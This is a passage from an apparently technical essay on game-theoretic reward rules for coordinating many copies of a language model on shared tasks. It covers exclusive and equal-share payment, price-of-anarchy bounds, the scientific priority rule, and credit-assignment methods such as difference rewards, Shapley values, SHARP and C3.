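The one-round game also assumes that one visit is enough to collect a task's whole value. Collet and Korman say this assumption may be too strong even for animals looking for food. If an instance tries to fix a bug and fails, a second attempt has some value.

Both rules also require someone to decide whether two instances did the same thing, which is hard even for one-word answers. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to name things such as a city or a color. Before counting matches, they stripped accents, corrected spelling by hand and had GPT-5 merge plurals and alternative names. Two hypotheses about a disease or two fixes for a bug can partly overlap, and then there may be no clear answer. Mistakes do more harm under the exclusive rule, because if a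 judge wrongly matches two different pieces of work, both instances lose their whole reward, whereas with equal shares each loses half. The exclusive rule also gives an instance more reason to keep rivals off its task.

### Choosing with the right probabilities

Randomizing is the theory's more demanding requirement for language models. The best strategy in the two-bug game is to choose the larger bug 62.5% of the time, and a model that chooses it every time gains nothing from the exclusive rule.

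*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested this skill on its own by telling six models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, ranging from 1% to 99%. With reasoning turned on and unequal probabilities, four of the models chose the more likely letter every time, and the other two almost always did. If instances of such a model were told to take the larger bug with probability 0.625, nearly all of them would take it, and coverage would be close to 1, the same as with full pay. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) had already found this problem. Models asked to answer "1" 49% of the time nearly always answered "0". In a gene-matching problem, five models correctly worked out that they should pick one gene 40% of the time, then picked the other on nearly every run.

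Access to a random number fixes most of this. When Foster let the models call a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. But using the tool was optional. In a two-player game where predictable play loses money, Claude Haiku 5.5 drew a number in nearly every decision, while Gemma 4 31B did so in only 7% of the decisions where the prizes were unequal. Without the tool, Gemma worked out the equilibrium probabilities but then argued for a single choice in all 16 of the replies that Foster read in detail.

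When the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either option, the models mostly chose the one listed first in the prompt. Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its replies as the row player in this version of the game. A developer might therefore be able to spread instances across tasks of equal value just by shuffling the task list for each instance.

Random draws can also work over repeated choices. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), 81 copies of a model sat on a grid, and each saw only its own state and its neighbors'. Without outside randomness, every copy kept choosing the option that looked best. When the copies could roll a die and set its odds themselves, conflicts eventually fell to zero in both runs.

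A developer who can give copies random numbers can often assign them different tasks too, which would raise coverage in the two-bug game from 1.225 to 1.6. Payment rules therefore matter more where nobody can assign the work, such as in a bug bounty that attracts instances of one model run by many separate customers.

### Tests on language models

The closest test of the exclusive rule so far comes from Ballestero and colleagues. In November 2025 they asked 16 models 12 open-ended questions, 50 times each. One version of the prompt required only a valid answer. Another set up the exclusive rule with two players and options of equal value, offering the model a reward only if a second language model gave a different answer.

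Rewarding only different answers reduced how often two copies of the same model gave the same answer from 58% to 27%, but this was still well above the rate for people, which fell from 14% to 4%. Choosing uniformly at random would produce a match 8% of the time for months, 4% for letters of the alphabet, and less for cities. The models varied widely, with DeepSeek-R1 matching its copy 11% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 93%. All of these models are now more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

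The models' written reasoning suggests why they fell short. They often reasoned that they should avoid the obvious answer and choose an obscure one, but two copies that reason this way can settle on the same obscure answer. Telling the models to list many valid answers and pick one at random reduced matches. Pairing different models cut the match rate to 9%. Changing what the models were told about the other player made little difference on average.

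Yuan and colleagues' target-clearing task also works like the exclusive rule, repeated over ten steps, because instances that choose the same target clear nothing. Two players choosing uniformly at random among the remaining targets would clear all eight within the ten steps about 98% of the time. Instances with role labels and ordinary reasoning succeeded only 40.7% of the time. When the prompt told each instance to predict the other's choice and respond to it, success rose to 72.7%, although the predictions were right only about 30% of the time. So most of the failures in this task came from poor randomizing, and choosing at random would have worked almost as well as the rule for dividing the targets.

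Some models duplicate each other's choices because they choose the wrong strategy, not only because they fail to randomize. Sinishaw and colleagues asked models to state the probability of each action and calculated the payoffs from those numbers, so the models never had to randomize. The open-weight models that still duplicated each other's choices must have put most of their probability on the same action.

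No experiment appears to compare the equal-share and exclusive rules on language models. Ballestero et al. and Yuan et al. both used options of equal value, for which the two rules have the same symmetric equilibrium. A useful test would need tasks of unequal value and a random-number tool, and would vary only the payment after a collision.

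## Price-of-anarchy results for tasks that overlap

The analysis so far has covered instances that choose blindly and can all do every task. Many teams instead work from a shared list that shows who is on which task, so an instance can switch after seeing what the others chose. If every instance can do every task and they switch one at a time, the exclusive rule leads to the highest total value. An instance on a duplicate earns nothing, so it moves to an open task, and an instance on a task worth 0.6 moves if one worth 0.8 is open. The moves stop only when $k$ instances hold the $k$ most valuable tasks, which gives the full 1.6 in the two-bug game.

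Copies of a model often differ in what they can access or have already read, though. One may have the password to a database, while another has read the relevant code. Their tasks may also overlap only partly, as when two test suites check some of the same functions. Either complication can leave a team stuck with a poor division of labor, even when every copy can see that it is poor.

### The covering game

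*Covering Games* (Gairing, 2010) describes a game in which each player has its own list of options, and each option is a set of one or more tasks. The team score is coverage, and each of the $\ell$ players on task $x$ again receives the task's value $f(x)$ times $C(\ell)$.

A covering game always has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. To see why, let $\ell_x$ be the number of players on task $x$ and define

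$$\Phi=\sum_x f(x)\,\bigl[C(1)+C(2)+\dots+C(\ell_x)\bigr].$$

When one player switches, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. If players switch one at a time and only when they gain, $\Phi$ keeps rising, so they can never return to an earlier arrangement and must eventually stop. Under the exclusive rule, $\Phi$ equals coverage, so each switch improves the team score, but the players can still stop at an arrangement that scores well below the best one.

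### Vetta's bound of 2

In 2002 Adrian Vetta proved a limit on how bad such a stopping point can be. *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (2022) lists his conditions. The team score must be *submodular*, meaning that a piece of work adds less when the team has already done more. Each player's reward must be at least its marginal contribution, and the total reward must not exceed the team score. If extra work also never lowers the score, the price of anarchy is at most 2.

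The proof is short. Let $W$ be the team score, $a$ an equilibrium, $o$ the best arrangement and $u_i$ the pay of player $i$. Imagine adding all the work in $o$ on top of the work in $a$. The total is worth at least $W(o)$. Because of diminishing returns, player $i$'s share of the added work is worth no more than it would be if $i$ dropped its current task and switched to it. That value is at most what $i$ would earn by switching, written $u_i(o_i,a_{-i})$, and at equilibrium nobody can earn more by switching. So

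$$W(o)\le W(a)+\sum_i u_i(o_i,a_{-i})\le W(a)+\sum_i u_i(a)\le 2\,W(a).$$

Gairing notes that a covering game meets the conditions if the players on a task never receive more in total than the task is worth. The equal-share and exclusive rules satisfy this, but giving each player the task's full value does not. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) show in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* that a small deduction for collisions hardly helps. Suppose ten instances can each do any of ten tasks, nine worth 1 and one worth slightly more than 1.11, and a collision cuts each instance's reward by 10%. All ten instances choose the most valuable task, since 90% of its value is still more than 1. The team gets about 1.11 out of a possible 10.11.

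The other conditions can fail in ordinary software work. Two halves of a database migration may be worth 1 together and nothing separately, which violates diminishing returns. If two instances are each working on a minor task worth 0.01, neither gains by switching to its half of the migration alone, and the team gets 0.02 instead of 1. Extra work can also do damage, for example by breaking code that others rely on. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016) explain in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* that in that case Vetta's result holds only with an additional loss term, whose size depends on which team score is used.

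### A deadlock between two instances

Two instances and three tasks are enough for a team to lose the full half that Vetta's bound allows. Instance 1 can do task A or B, each worth 1. Instance 2 can do A or C, and C is worth nothing. The best arrangement puts instance 1 on B and instance 2 on A, for a team score of 2.

Now suppose instance 1 is on A and instance 2 is on C. Under the exclusive rule, which here rewards each instance with its marginal contribution, instance 1 receives 1 and would still receive 1 on B. Instance 2 receives nothing and would still receive nothing if it joined A. Neither gains by moving, so the team's value stays at 1.

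Giving both instances the whole team score as their reward doesn't help, because neither can raise it by moving alone. In general this reward has the same equilibria as marginal-contribution rewards, because the two differ only by the value of what the other instances do, which an instance can't change by moving. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, point out that the shared reward has a price of anarchy of 2, although it may look like the natural choice.

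Equal shares end the deadlock. Instance 2 joins A because it can earn 0.5 there. This cuts Instance 1's reward on A from 1 to 0.5, so Instance 1 moves to B, where it earns 1. The team's total reaches 2 after a stage in which both instances did the same task.

The deadlock matters less if the team score is a training reward. Let $q$ be the probability that instance 1 chooses B and $r$ the probability that instance 2 chooses A. The expected score is $1+qr$. As long as each instance sometimes tries its other option, training finds that both should do so more often, and the policy moves towards 2. But a small change in the values creates a real trap. If B is worth 0.9 and C is worth 0.1, the expected score is

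$$1.1-0.1q-0.1r+qr.$$

When both probabilities start below 10%, training pushes them to zero and the team stays at 1.1 instead of reaching 1.9. More exploration early in training could avoid this. A deployed model that only reads about the reward in its prompt has to work out the two-step move itself or send a message.

### The trade-off between anarchy and stability

Equal shares work in this example because they reward instance 2 for joining a task that was already covered. In other cases, the same reward causes duplication. Suppose two instances can both do task D, worth 1, and each also has a task of its own worth 0.4. With equal shares, both choose D, since a share of 0.5 is more than 0.4, and the team gets 1 instead of 1.4. Under the exclusive rule, one of them leaves D and the team gets 1.4.

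The loss from equal shares grows with the number of instances. If $k$ instances can all do D and each has its own task worth just under $1/k$, all of them choose D. The best arrangement is worth almost $2-1/k$ times as much, or almost 1.9 times for ten instances. Everyone choosing D is the only equilibrium, so the price of stability equals the price of anarchy.

Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated both prices for every rule of this kind when each player does one task at a time and at most $k$ players can reach the same task. They write the ratios the other way up; as defined here, they are

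$$\text{price of anarchy}=1+\max\Bigl\{\max_{1\le j<k}\bigl[jC(j)-C(j+1)\bigr],\;(k-1)\,C(k)\Bigr\},$$

$$\text{price of stability}=1+\max_{1\le j\le k}(j-1)\,C(j).$$

These are worst cases over all possible sets of tasks, values and access, since the designer has to choose the rule before knowing them.

The trade-off depends mostly on $C(2)$, the payment to two instances on the same task. Setting $j=1$ in the first formula shows that the price of anarchy is at least $2-C(2)$, and setting $j=2$ in the second shows that the price of stability is at least $1+C(2)$, so the two always sum to at least 3. A designer who wants the best arrangement to be stable in every case must use the exclusive rule, $C(2)=0$, and accept a price of anarchy of 2.

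Gairing had already found the rule with the lowest price of anarchy. When the number of players is unknown, it is

$$C(\ell)=(\ell-1)!\;\frac{e-\sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1}1/j!}{e-1},$$

which pays each player 42% of the task's value when two share it, 25% when three do and 18% when four do. These payments fall between those of the equal-share and exclusive rules. The price of anarchy is $e/(e-1)$, about 1.58, and Gairing proved that no rule based only on the number of players on a task can do better. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that any rule achieving this also has a price of stability of 1.58, so the best arrangement may not be an equilibrium at all.

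For two instances, Gairing's formula for a known number of players gives equal shares, and both prices are 1.5. For larger teams, equal shares do badly on both measures. The table gives the worst cases for ten instances.

| Rule | Pay to each of two on a task | Pay to each of three | Pay to each of four | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full pay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
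| Equal shares | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Exclusive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Gairing's best rule | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Gairing's rule, cut off after three | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.40 |

The rule in the last row looks like a better practical choice than the one above it. It gives up 0.02 on the price of anarchy and gains 0.18 on the price of stability, and its two prices add up to exactly 3. Gairing introduced such cutoffs so that players wouldn't keep switching for a very long time, which can happen without a cutoff because a move may raise $\Phi$ by only a tiny amount. With payments of 1, 0.4 and 0.2 and whole-number task values, every move raises $\Phi$ by at least 0.2. Since $\Phi$ can't exceed 1.6 times the total value of all the tasks, the players make at most eight moves per unit of total value.

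When each option covers several tasks, the guarantee of 1.58 is as good as any that central planning can offer in reasonable time, even with complete information, unless widely held beliefs about computational difficulty are wrong. When each instance takes just one task, however, standard matching algorithms find the best assignment quickly, so a developer who controls all the instances and knows what each can do has no reason to accept a loss of up to 37% from a payment rule.

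All these figures describe the outcome once instances stop switching tasks, so they leave out the effort wasted by switching. An instance that abandons a half-finished task wastes the work it has done, and the next instance to take it may have to reread the same files. The theory also assumes that instances see the current state of the list, which the two coding agents working on libexpat did not.

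### Publishing one more fact

The trade-off applies to rules that use only a task's value and the number of players on it. Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that players can achieve the best result on both measures if they have a little more information, loosely described as the largest task value not yet covered.

The rule compares two values for each player. The first is the value of the best task on the player's own list that nobody else is doing. The second is the value of the best open task that the team could cover through handovers, in which the player takes over someone's task and the displaced player either moves to the open task or takes over a third player's task, and so on. If the second value is larger, Gairing's rule sets the player's pay, so joining an occupied task earns something. Otherwise the exclusive rule applies. The resulting price of anarchy is 1.58 and the price of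 stability is 1.

A shared task board could show each instance these two numbers. In the deadlock, instance 2 would see that its own best open task is worth 0, but that B, worth 1, could be covered if instance 2 took over A. The board would therefore offer it half the reward for joining A. Once it joined, instance 1 would see that no task available through a handover is worth more than B, which it can do itself. The exclusive rule would then apply to instance 1, so it would earn nothing by staying on A and 1 by moving to B.

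The same board would prevent the duplication on task D. With one instance on D and the other on its own task, a handover would only exchange one task worth 0.4 for another. The second instance would get no reward for joining D, and the best arrangement would remain.

A board that showed the most valuable open task could backfire if no instance were able to do that task. Its value would stay at the top of the board, and instances would keep collecting partial rewards for duplicate work. To avoid this, the board needs information about what every instance can do. If each instance takes one task, that information is also enough to calculate the best assignment directly.

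### Dividing labor among scientists

Philosophers and economists have studied the same problem in science, where researchers choose their own projects and compete for credit. Philip Kitcher wrote in 1990 about how a community should divide its cognitive labor. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), by Michael Strevens, builds on Kitcher's work and explains why science gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argued that this rule spreads researchers efficiently over competing programs, although it looks wasteful because it gives no credit for effort or for a close second. As more researchers join the most promising program, each one's chance of winning the credit falls, until a less promising program with fewer rivals offers a better chance.

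Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren studied the allocation of credit with the tools of game theory. In their model, as Carmon and colleagues describe it, each researcher $i$ picks one project $j$, which has importance $w_j$, and succeeds with probability $p_{ij}$, independently of the others. The community's score is the expected importance of the projects that at least one researcher completes:

$$\sum_j w_j\Bigl(1-\prod_{i\text{ on }j}(1-p_{ij})\Bigr).$$

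Researchers who succeed at a project share its credit equally. This is the covering game with a chance of failure, so a second researcher on a project makes success more likely. The price of anarchy is at most 2, and for $n$ identical researchers it is $2-1/n$ in the worst case, the same as for equal shares in the covering game.

Suppose two equally able researchers can choose between an easy problem worth 1, which each would solve with probability 0.8, and a hard problem worth 3, which each would solve with probability 0.15. If they split up, the expected score is 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25. If both take the easy problem, it is 0.96. But each then expects 0.48 in credit, which is more than the 0.45 they would expect from switching to the hard problem, so both stay on the easy one.

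Kleinberg and Oren (2022), in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, proved that "misallocating" credit can lead selfish researchers to the best arrangement. One of two ways to do this is to give a project more credit than its importance warrants. In the example, treating the hard problem as worth 3.5 raises its expected credit to 0.525, and one researcher switches to it. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) describes Kleinberg and Oren's main finding as being that communities may have to over-reward their key challenges so that somebody solves them.

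A community can also give some researchers more credit than they have earned. Suppose that when two researchers solve the same problem, the more famous one gets all the credit, an extreme form of what the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. The less famous researcher then expects only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 from the easy problem, which is exactly what a second researcher adds to the score, and moves to the hard one. If the researchers are otherwise identical, strictly ranking them by fame always leads to the best result. The most famous takes the best project, and each of the others takes whichever project gains the most from one more person. No other arrangement scores higher, because each extra person on a project adds less than the one before.

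Copies of a model have no fame, but assigning each an arbitrary number could serve the same purpose. If the lowest-numbered instance on a task receives the task's full value, instance 1 takes the larger bug in the two-bug game and instance 2 takes the smaller one. They don't need to see each other's choices, only to know their own numbers and the rule. The total reward equals coverage.

Ranking doesn't always work when instances have different abilities. In the A/B/C example, it breaks the deadlock only if instance 2 ranks above instance 1, because instance 2 can then take A for the full reward. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, note that Kleinberg and Oren also found cases in which the credit system can't be adjusted enough to produce the best result. Even when suitable rewards exist, finding them may be impractical. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2016)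 reports that in a related game, where agents with different aptitudes each choose one task, calculating the best rewards is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large teams.

Carmon and colleagues tried a simpler adjustment that needs no central calculation. They kept equal shares but subtracted a small "scoop penalty" based on the chance that someone else succeeds at the same project. For identical researchers, this reduced the worst-case price of anarchy from 2 to below 1.5. In simulations with 50 identical researchers and 100 projects, it improved the results by over 10% and brought them close to the best possible. The deduction helps because equal shares pay too much when several researchers succeed at the same project. In the two-bug game, fines made coverage worse when the designer added them to the exclusive rule, which already pays the right amount.

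### When the priority rule misallocates labor

The case for the priority rule assumes that credit goes to whoever was first. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider argue that it often goes to the person others hear about first. James Sakoda developed a computer model of segregation before Thomas Schelling did, but the basic version bears Schelling's name, partly because he wrote an accessible book about it. In Rubin and Schneider's model, news of a discovery spreads through a social network, and well-connected researchers get credit at the expense of marginalized ones who did the same work. This can shift researchers away from the efficient division of labor that Strevens described.

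An orchestrator could make the same mistake if it credited the first report it read. A fast instance, or one that wrote shorter reports, would then get credit for work that others had finished earlier. In training, that would reward reporting quickly instead of choosing tasks well.

Racing for a prize can also attract too many researchers to one problem, even when the credit goes to the right person. In Bergstrom and colleagues' model, researchers decide whether to pay a fixed cost and leave their usual work to join a race. In one example, the prize is 20 and entry costs 4. Alice, a leading researcher, would expect a net gain of 11 if she worked alone. Bob, who has half her resources, joins because he expects to gain 1, but this lowers Alice's expected gain to 6 and leaves them with a combined expected gain of 7. Bob's entry makes the solution arrive sooner, but if speed has no value to society,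 the 4 he spent to enter is wasted. If speed is very valuable, too few researchers may join.

Bergstrom and colleagues show that rewarding partial results can also delay the full solution, because some researchers leave once they have collected the credit for the easy stages. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* recommends dividing a large project into many small subtasks and giving credit for each in proportion to its difficulty. For a team of instances, someone has to estimate the difficulty of each part before the work begins. If the estimate for the last and hardest part is too low, the instances would leave it undone.

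## Credit for marginal contribution

Reward rules based on which instance chose which task require a list of tasks with known values, and much joint work has no such list. When several instances debug a program or write a report together, the designer may be able to score only the finished product. The designer can then set each instance's reward equal to its marginal contribution, which is the team's score minus what the score would have been without that instance.

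### A reward that moves with the team score

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this idea at NASA in the late 1990s. Let $G$ be the team score, $a_i$ what instance $i$ does, and $a_{-i}$ what all the others do. The *difference reward* of instance $i$ is

$$D_i=G(a_i,a_{-i})-G(a_{-i}),$$

where the second term is the score without $i$. If instance $i$ switches to some other action $a_i'$ while the others carry on as before, the second term stays the same, so

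$$D_i(a_i',a_{-i})-D_i(a_i,a_{-i})=G(a_i',a_{-i})-G(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

An instance that raises its own reward therefore raises the team score by the same amount. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call rewards with this kind of alignment *factored*. If every instance's reward is the whole team score, the rewards are trivially factored too.

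The guarantee covers only changes by one instance at a time. Wolpert and colleagues considered a different test, which requires any change that raises every instance's reward to raise the team score too. Splitting the team score among the instances always passes this test, because the rewards add up to the score, but this method still failed badly in their experiment.

In the experiment, 168 simulated agents each picked one of seven nights to go to a bar each week. A night with $y$ visitors was worth $y\,e^{-y/6}$, which peaks at six visitors. There were far too many agents to keep every night near that peak, so the best arrangement put six of them on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Each agent kept its own estimate of the reward for each night and updated it from the rewards it received.

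When the agents on a night split its value equally, they spread out to about 24 a night, and in a typical run a week was worth 3.25. With difference rewards they found the best arrangement, worth 13.05. In that arrangement, an agent on the crowded night earns almost nothing under either rule. With equal division it could earn 0.31 by joining a night with six others, so it moves, and the other agents on the crowded night do the same. With difference rewards, a seventh visitor slightly lowers the night's total value, so the agent would earn about −0.03 by moving and it stays.

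Agents rewarded with the team score also reached the best result, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents given difference rewards. In a version where only one night had any value, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. Both rewards give an agent the same reasons to move, but they differ in how much they depend on the other 167 agents.

### Two instances, one find

Suppose two instances make the same discovery, worth 1. If either had been absent, the team would still have made it, so each has a marginal contribution of 0 and neither gets credit, even though the discovery is valuable.

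The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this. Imagine that the instances join the team one at a time in a random order, and credit each with what it adds when it arrives. The Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. Whichever instance arrives first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each averages 1/2. For a team $N$ and every group $S$ that leaves out instance $i$, the formula is

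$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[G(S\cup\{i\})-G(S)\bigr].$$

Shapley values always add up to the team score (taking the score of an empty team as zero). Difference rewards can add up to less or more:

| What the two instances do | Team score | Difference reward of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Make the same find, worth 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
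| Make two different finds, each worth 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Each complete half of a job that is worthless unless finished | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

When the team score is coverage, both formulas match payment rules from the earlier sections. The marginal contribution is the exclusive rule. The Shapley value is the equal-share rule, because each of the $\ell$ instances on a task is equally likely to arrive first. In the two-bug game, difference rewards therefore lead learners to the best symmetric strategy, while Shapley values make them choose the larger bug too often.

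Shapley values aren't factored, so an instance can earn more by joining an occupied task even though the team score falls, as with task D. An agent can also increase its share by appearing under several identities. However, Shapley values still give some reward for work that another instance has already covered, which broke the deadlock over tasks A, B and C.

When a duplicated find earns zero, each instance learns to look elsewhere, but only one of them should. Once one leaves, the other's reward rises to 1, but if both leave together, the team loses the find. Copies that share weights are especially prone to this because one update changes them all. If, after each round of the two-bug game, the model switched entirely to whichever bug would have given a single instance the higher reward, both instances would move from the larger bug to the smaller one and then back, for an average coverage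 of 0.8. Staying on the larger bug would give coverage of 1. Small updates avoid the problem because the expected reward for the larger bug rises as the instances become less likely to choose it, and the probability of choosing it settles at the best value, 0.625.

Instances will still miss some finds if searching lowers the team's score. If each instance that searches lowers the score by 0.1 and every search succeeds, two instances with difference rewards settle on searching 90% of the time each, and both skip the find in 1% of rounds. Ten instances search 23% of the time each, and all ten skip it in 7.7% of rounds. No symmetric strategy has a higher expected score after these deductions, so the occasional miss is worth accepting. The misses would be a real loss if the owner didn't care about the deduction and the trainer had added it for some other reason, such as to discourage long answers.

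### When every copy learns from the team score

Developers who train copies with shared weights can skip individual credit and give every copy the team score. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, this changes the weights on average in the direction

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[G]=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,G\;\nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid o_i)\,\bigr],$$

where $\pi(a_i\mid o_i)$ is the probability of instance $i$'s action given what it observed, and $\nabla\log\pi$ is the change in the weights that makes that action more likely. For simplicity, take copies that act independently of one another. Subtracting from $G$ any quantity that doesn't depend on $a_i$ leaves the average update as it was. The probabilities of all the possible actions sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the pushes towards them cancel out.

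The team score without instance $i$ is one such quantity, so training on difference rewards changes the shared weights in the same way, on average, as training on the team score. The team score already gives these copies the right incentive, so marginal-contribution credit has nothing to correct. Shapley credit does change the average update, and in the two-bug game it makes the update worse.

Emmons and colleagues proved that if no small common change to the shared strategy raises the score, no single copy can raise it alone. Suppose one copy could raise the score by switching to some action. If every copy shifts a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ onto that action, the chance that exactly one copy's choice changes is proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the chance that two or more change is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The common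 change would then raise the score, which contradicts the assumption that no such change does.

A developer who has reached such a point will gain nothing by continuing to train just one copy. Switching to difference rewards doesn't help, because their average update at such a point is also zero. Emmons and colleagues checked how often there is a better asymmetric arrangement nearby, using randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. In 36% to 60% of the games, depending on their size, the best symmetric strategy they found was randomized, and the players could have improved on it by making their choices slightly different from one another.

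Without labels, trying to differentiate isn't always worthwhile. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action $a$, slightly more than 1 if one chooses $b$ and nine choose $c$, and nothing otherwise. Robots that randomize between $b$ and $c$ get the right split at most 39% of the time, so they should all choose $a$ as long as the bonus is small.

Training can also stop at a symmetric strategy that isn't the best one. Single optimization runs found the best known solution in as many as 93% of small random games but as few as 24% of harder ones, while the best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time. Restarting takes far more compute for a language model than for a small payoff table.

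Individual credit can reduce the noise in each update. Suppose an instance can do something useful, which adds 1 to the team score, or do nothing. A hundred other instances, each with its own weights, choose between the same two options by tossing a coin. Their combined contribution has a standard deviation of 5, so the first instance would have to try each option about 200 times before the difference of 1 stood out at two standard errors. With its difference reward, it would need to try each option only once.

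Sharing weights removes much of this noise when the copies have the same context. In the same example, the team score is above its average exactly when more copies than expected took the useful action. The pooled update then makes that action more likely, and never makes it less likely. The noise returns when copies have different roles. If a planner writes a bad plan and a searcher makes up for it, a shared score of 1 reinforces both behaviors, and it takes many more runs to tell them apart.

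Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, warn that shared final rewards can also encourage free-riding. The average update favors idleness only if it is harmless to the team or saves something the reward counts. But in a small batch of runs, an idle instance on a winning team gets the same credit as the one that solved the problem. Li and colleagues trained pairs in which one agent thinks and the other solves, and credited each agent by comparing the pair's result with the result when that agent was removed. This often improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the gain varied across models and datasets. These results are roughly what one would expect from a method that reduces noise without changing the goal.

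### Estimating the score without an instance

If the instances worked separately, the designer can find the score without one of them by deleting its output and scoring the rest, with no new runs of the model. If the instances read each other's messages, deleting one instance's output isn't enough. Suppose a worker finds a password and the planner copies it into its notes. If the designer deletes only the worker's message, the password stays in the notes and the worker gets zero credit. Wolpert and colleagues' guarantee requires removing everything the instance affected, which they call its *effect set*.

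The cleanest way to estimate an instance's marginal contribution is to rerun the team without it. For a team of ten, this takes ten extra runs for every original one, and more if the designer repeats each to average out luck. Exact Shapley values would require scoring every possible subset of the team, 1,024 in all. Most methods for language models use estimates that take less compute.

**Masking.** *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP (Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy). The method trains a planner, which splits a question into subtasks, and workers, which search the web or run code to answer them. One model with 8 billion parameters plays all the roles, with a different prompt for each. After a run, SHARP hides one worker's contribution, keeps the rest of the record, and checks whether the final answer is still correct. The worker's credit is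 the difference in correctness with and without its contribution. The paper gives the full Shapley formula, but SHARP computes only this marginal contribution. If two workers made the same find, each would get 0 for it, whereas the Shapley value would give each 1/2.

Such workers still get some reward, because SHARP adds a worker's marginal credit to the team's final score with equal weight, plus a small reward for valid tool use. The planner's extra credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. A planner that sends two workers after the same fact therefore gets less extra credit than one that sends a single worker. This directly discourages duplication, but it also discourages checking, because the average falls by half if a second worker verifies the first one's answer without changing it.

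The paper compares SHARP with MATPO, a method that gives every role the same final reward. Across four question-answering benchmarks, the average score was 30.81 with MATPO and 32.56 with SHARP. Most of the gain came from MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions and the only one of the four benchmarks used in training. The score there rose from 47.00 to 50.76, or about eight more correct answers on a test set of 200. On FRAMES, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 37.10 and 37.29. Crediting only the planner gave 47.60 on MuSiQue and crediting only the workers gave 48.00, so most of the improvement there appeared when both received credit.

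This credit roughly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. The trained team then used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100. With heavy use, the token savings might make up for the extra training time.

SHARP also gives a rare estimate of how often delegated work changes whether the answer is correct. After training, 13.0% of the workers turned a wrong answer into a right one, 4.4% did the reverse, and the remaining 83% made no difference. Presumably some of that 83% duplicated what the planner or another worker already knew, and others worked on questions the team would have failed anyway, but the paper doesn't separate these cases.

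In one of its examples of a harmful worker, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties did not exist yet but received negative credit, evidently because the answer key had a different answer. Any error in the team score also affects the marginal contributions calculated from it.

The "without $i$" score in a difference reward can be computed by replacing the instance's message instead of removing the instance. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, point out that the reward stays factored with any fixed substitute for the instance's action. They found that, under mild assumptions, subtracting the average score over the actions the instance might have taken leaves the least noise. In their test, each agent decided whether to include its own faulty sensor in a group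 so that the sensors' errors would cancel. With 1,000 sensors, agents that used this average achieved an error up to 20 times smaller than a simple search did. Agents that learned from the team score did worse than the search.

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar comparison to language models with a method called C3. The method replaces one message in a finished run with a different one, then lets the run continue from there to a new final reward. The credit is exact, apart from sampling error, if the written record contains everything that later agents read. Agents that edit files or use live websites would break this condition unless the developer could also restore the files and sites to their earlier state.

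In a chain of two agents, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages by running four continuations of each, then compared the ranking with a reference based on 16 continuations. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings. Two references of 16 continuations had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so 0.69 was close to the practical limit for this comparison. A model trained on the same runs to predict the reward produced rankings with a correlation of 0.29.

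Training a two-agent team with C3 gave better results than training it with MAGRPO, the stronger of the two baselines. C3 also used 37% fewer tokens than the other baseline, MAPPO, because when it replaces a message, it regenerates only the messages that follow. That saving shrinks as runs grow longer. Testing every message in a chain of 100 with four continuations each would mean regenerating nearly 20,000 messages, so a developer would have to choose which messages to test.

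**Learning to predict the score.** The predictor that did poorly in Chen and colleagues' comparison follows an older approach, also used in COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a 2018 method by Jakob Foerster and colleagues for small neural-network agents. COMA trains a *critic*, a separate network that predicts the team's future reward from all the agents' actions. To credit an agent, COMA takes the critic's prediction for the action the agent chose and subtracts its average prediction over the agent's alternative actions, much like Tumer and Wolpert's comparison. COMA needs no reruns, but the credit is only as accurate as the critic. The method is harder to apply to language models, because a single action may be a page of text with countless alternatives.

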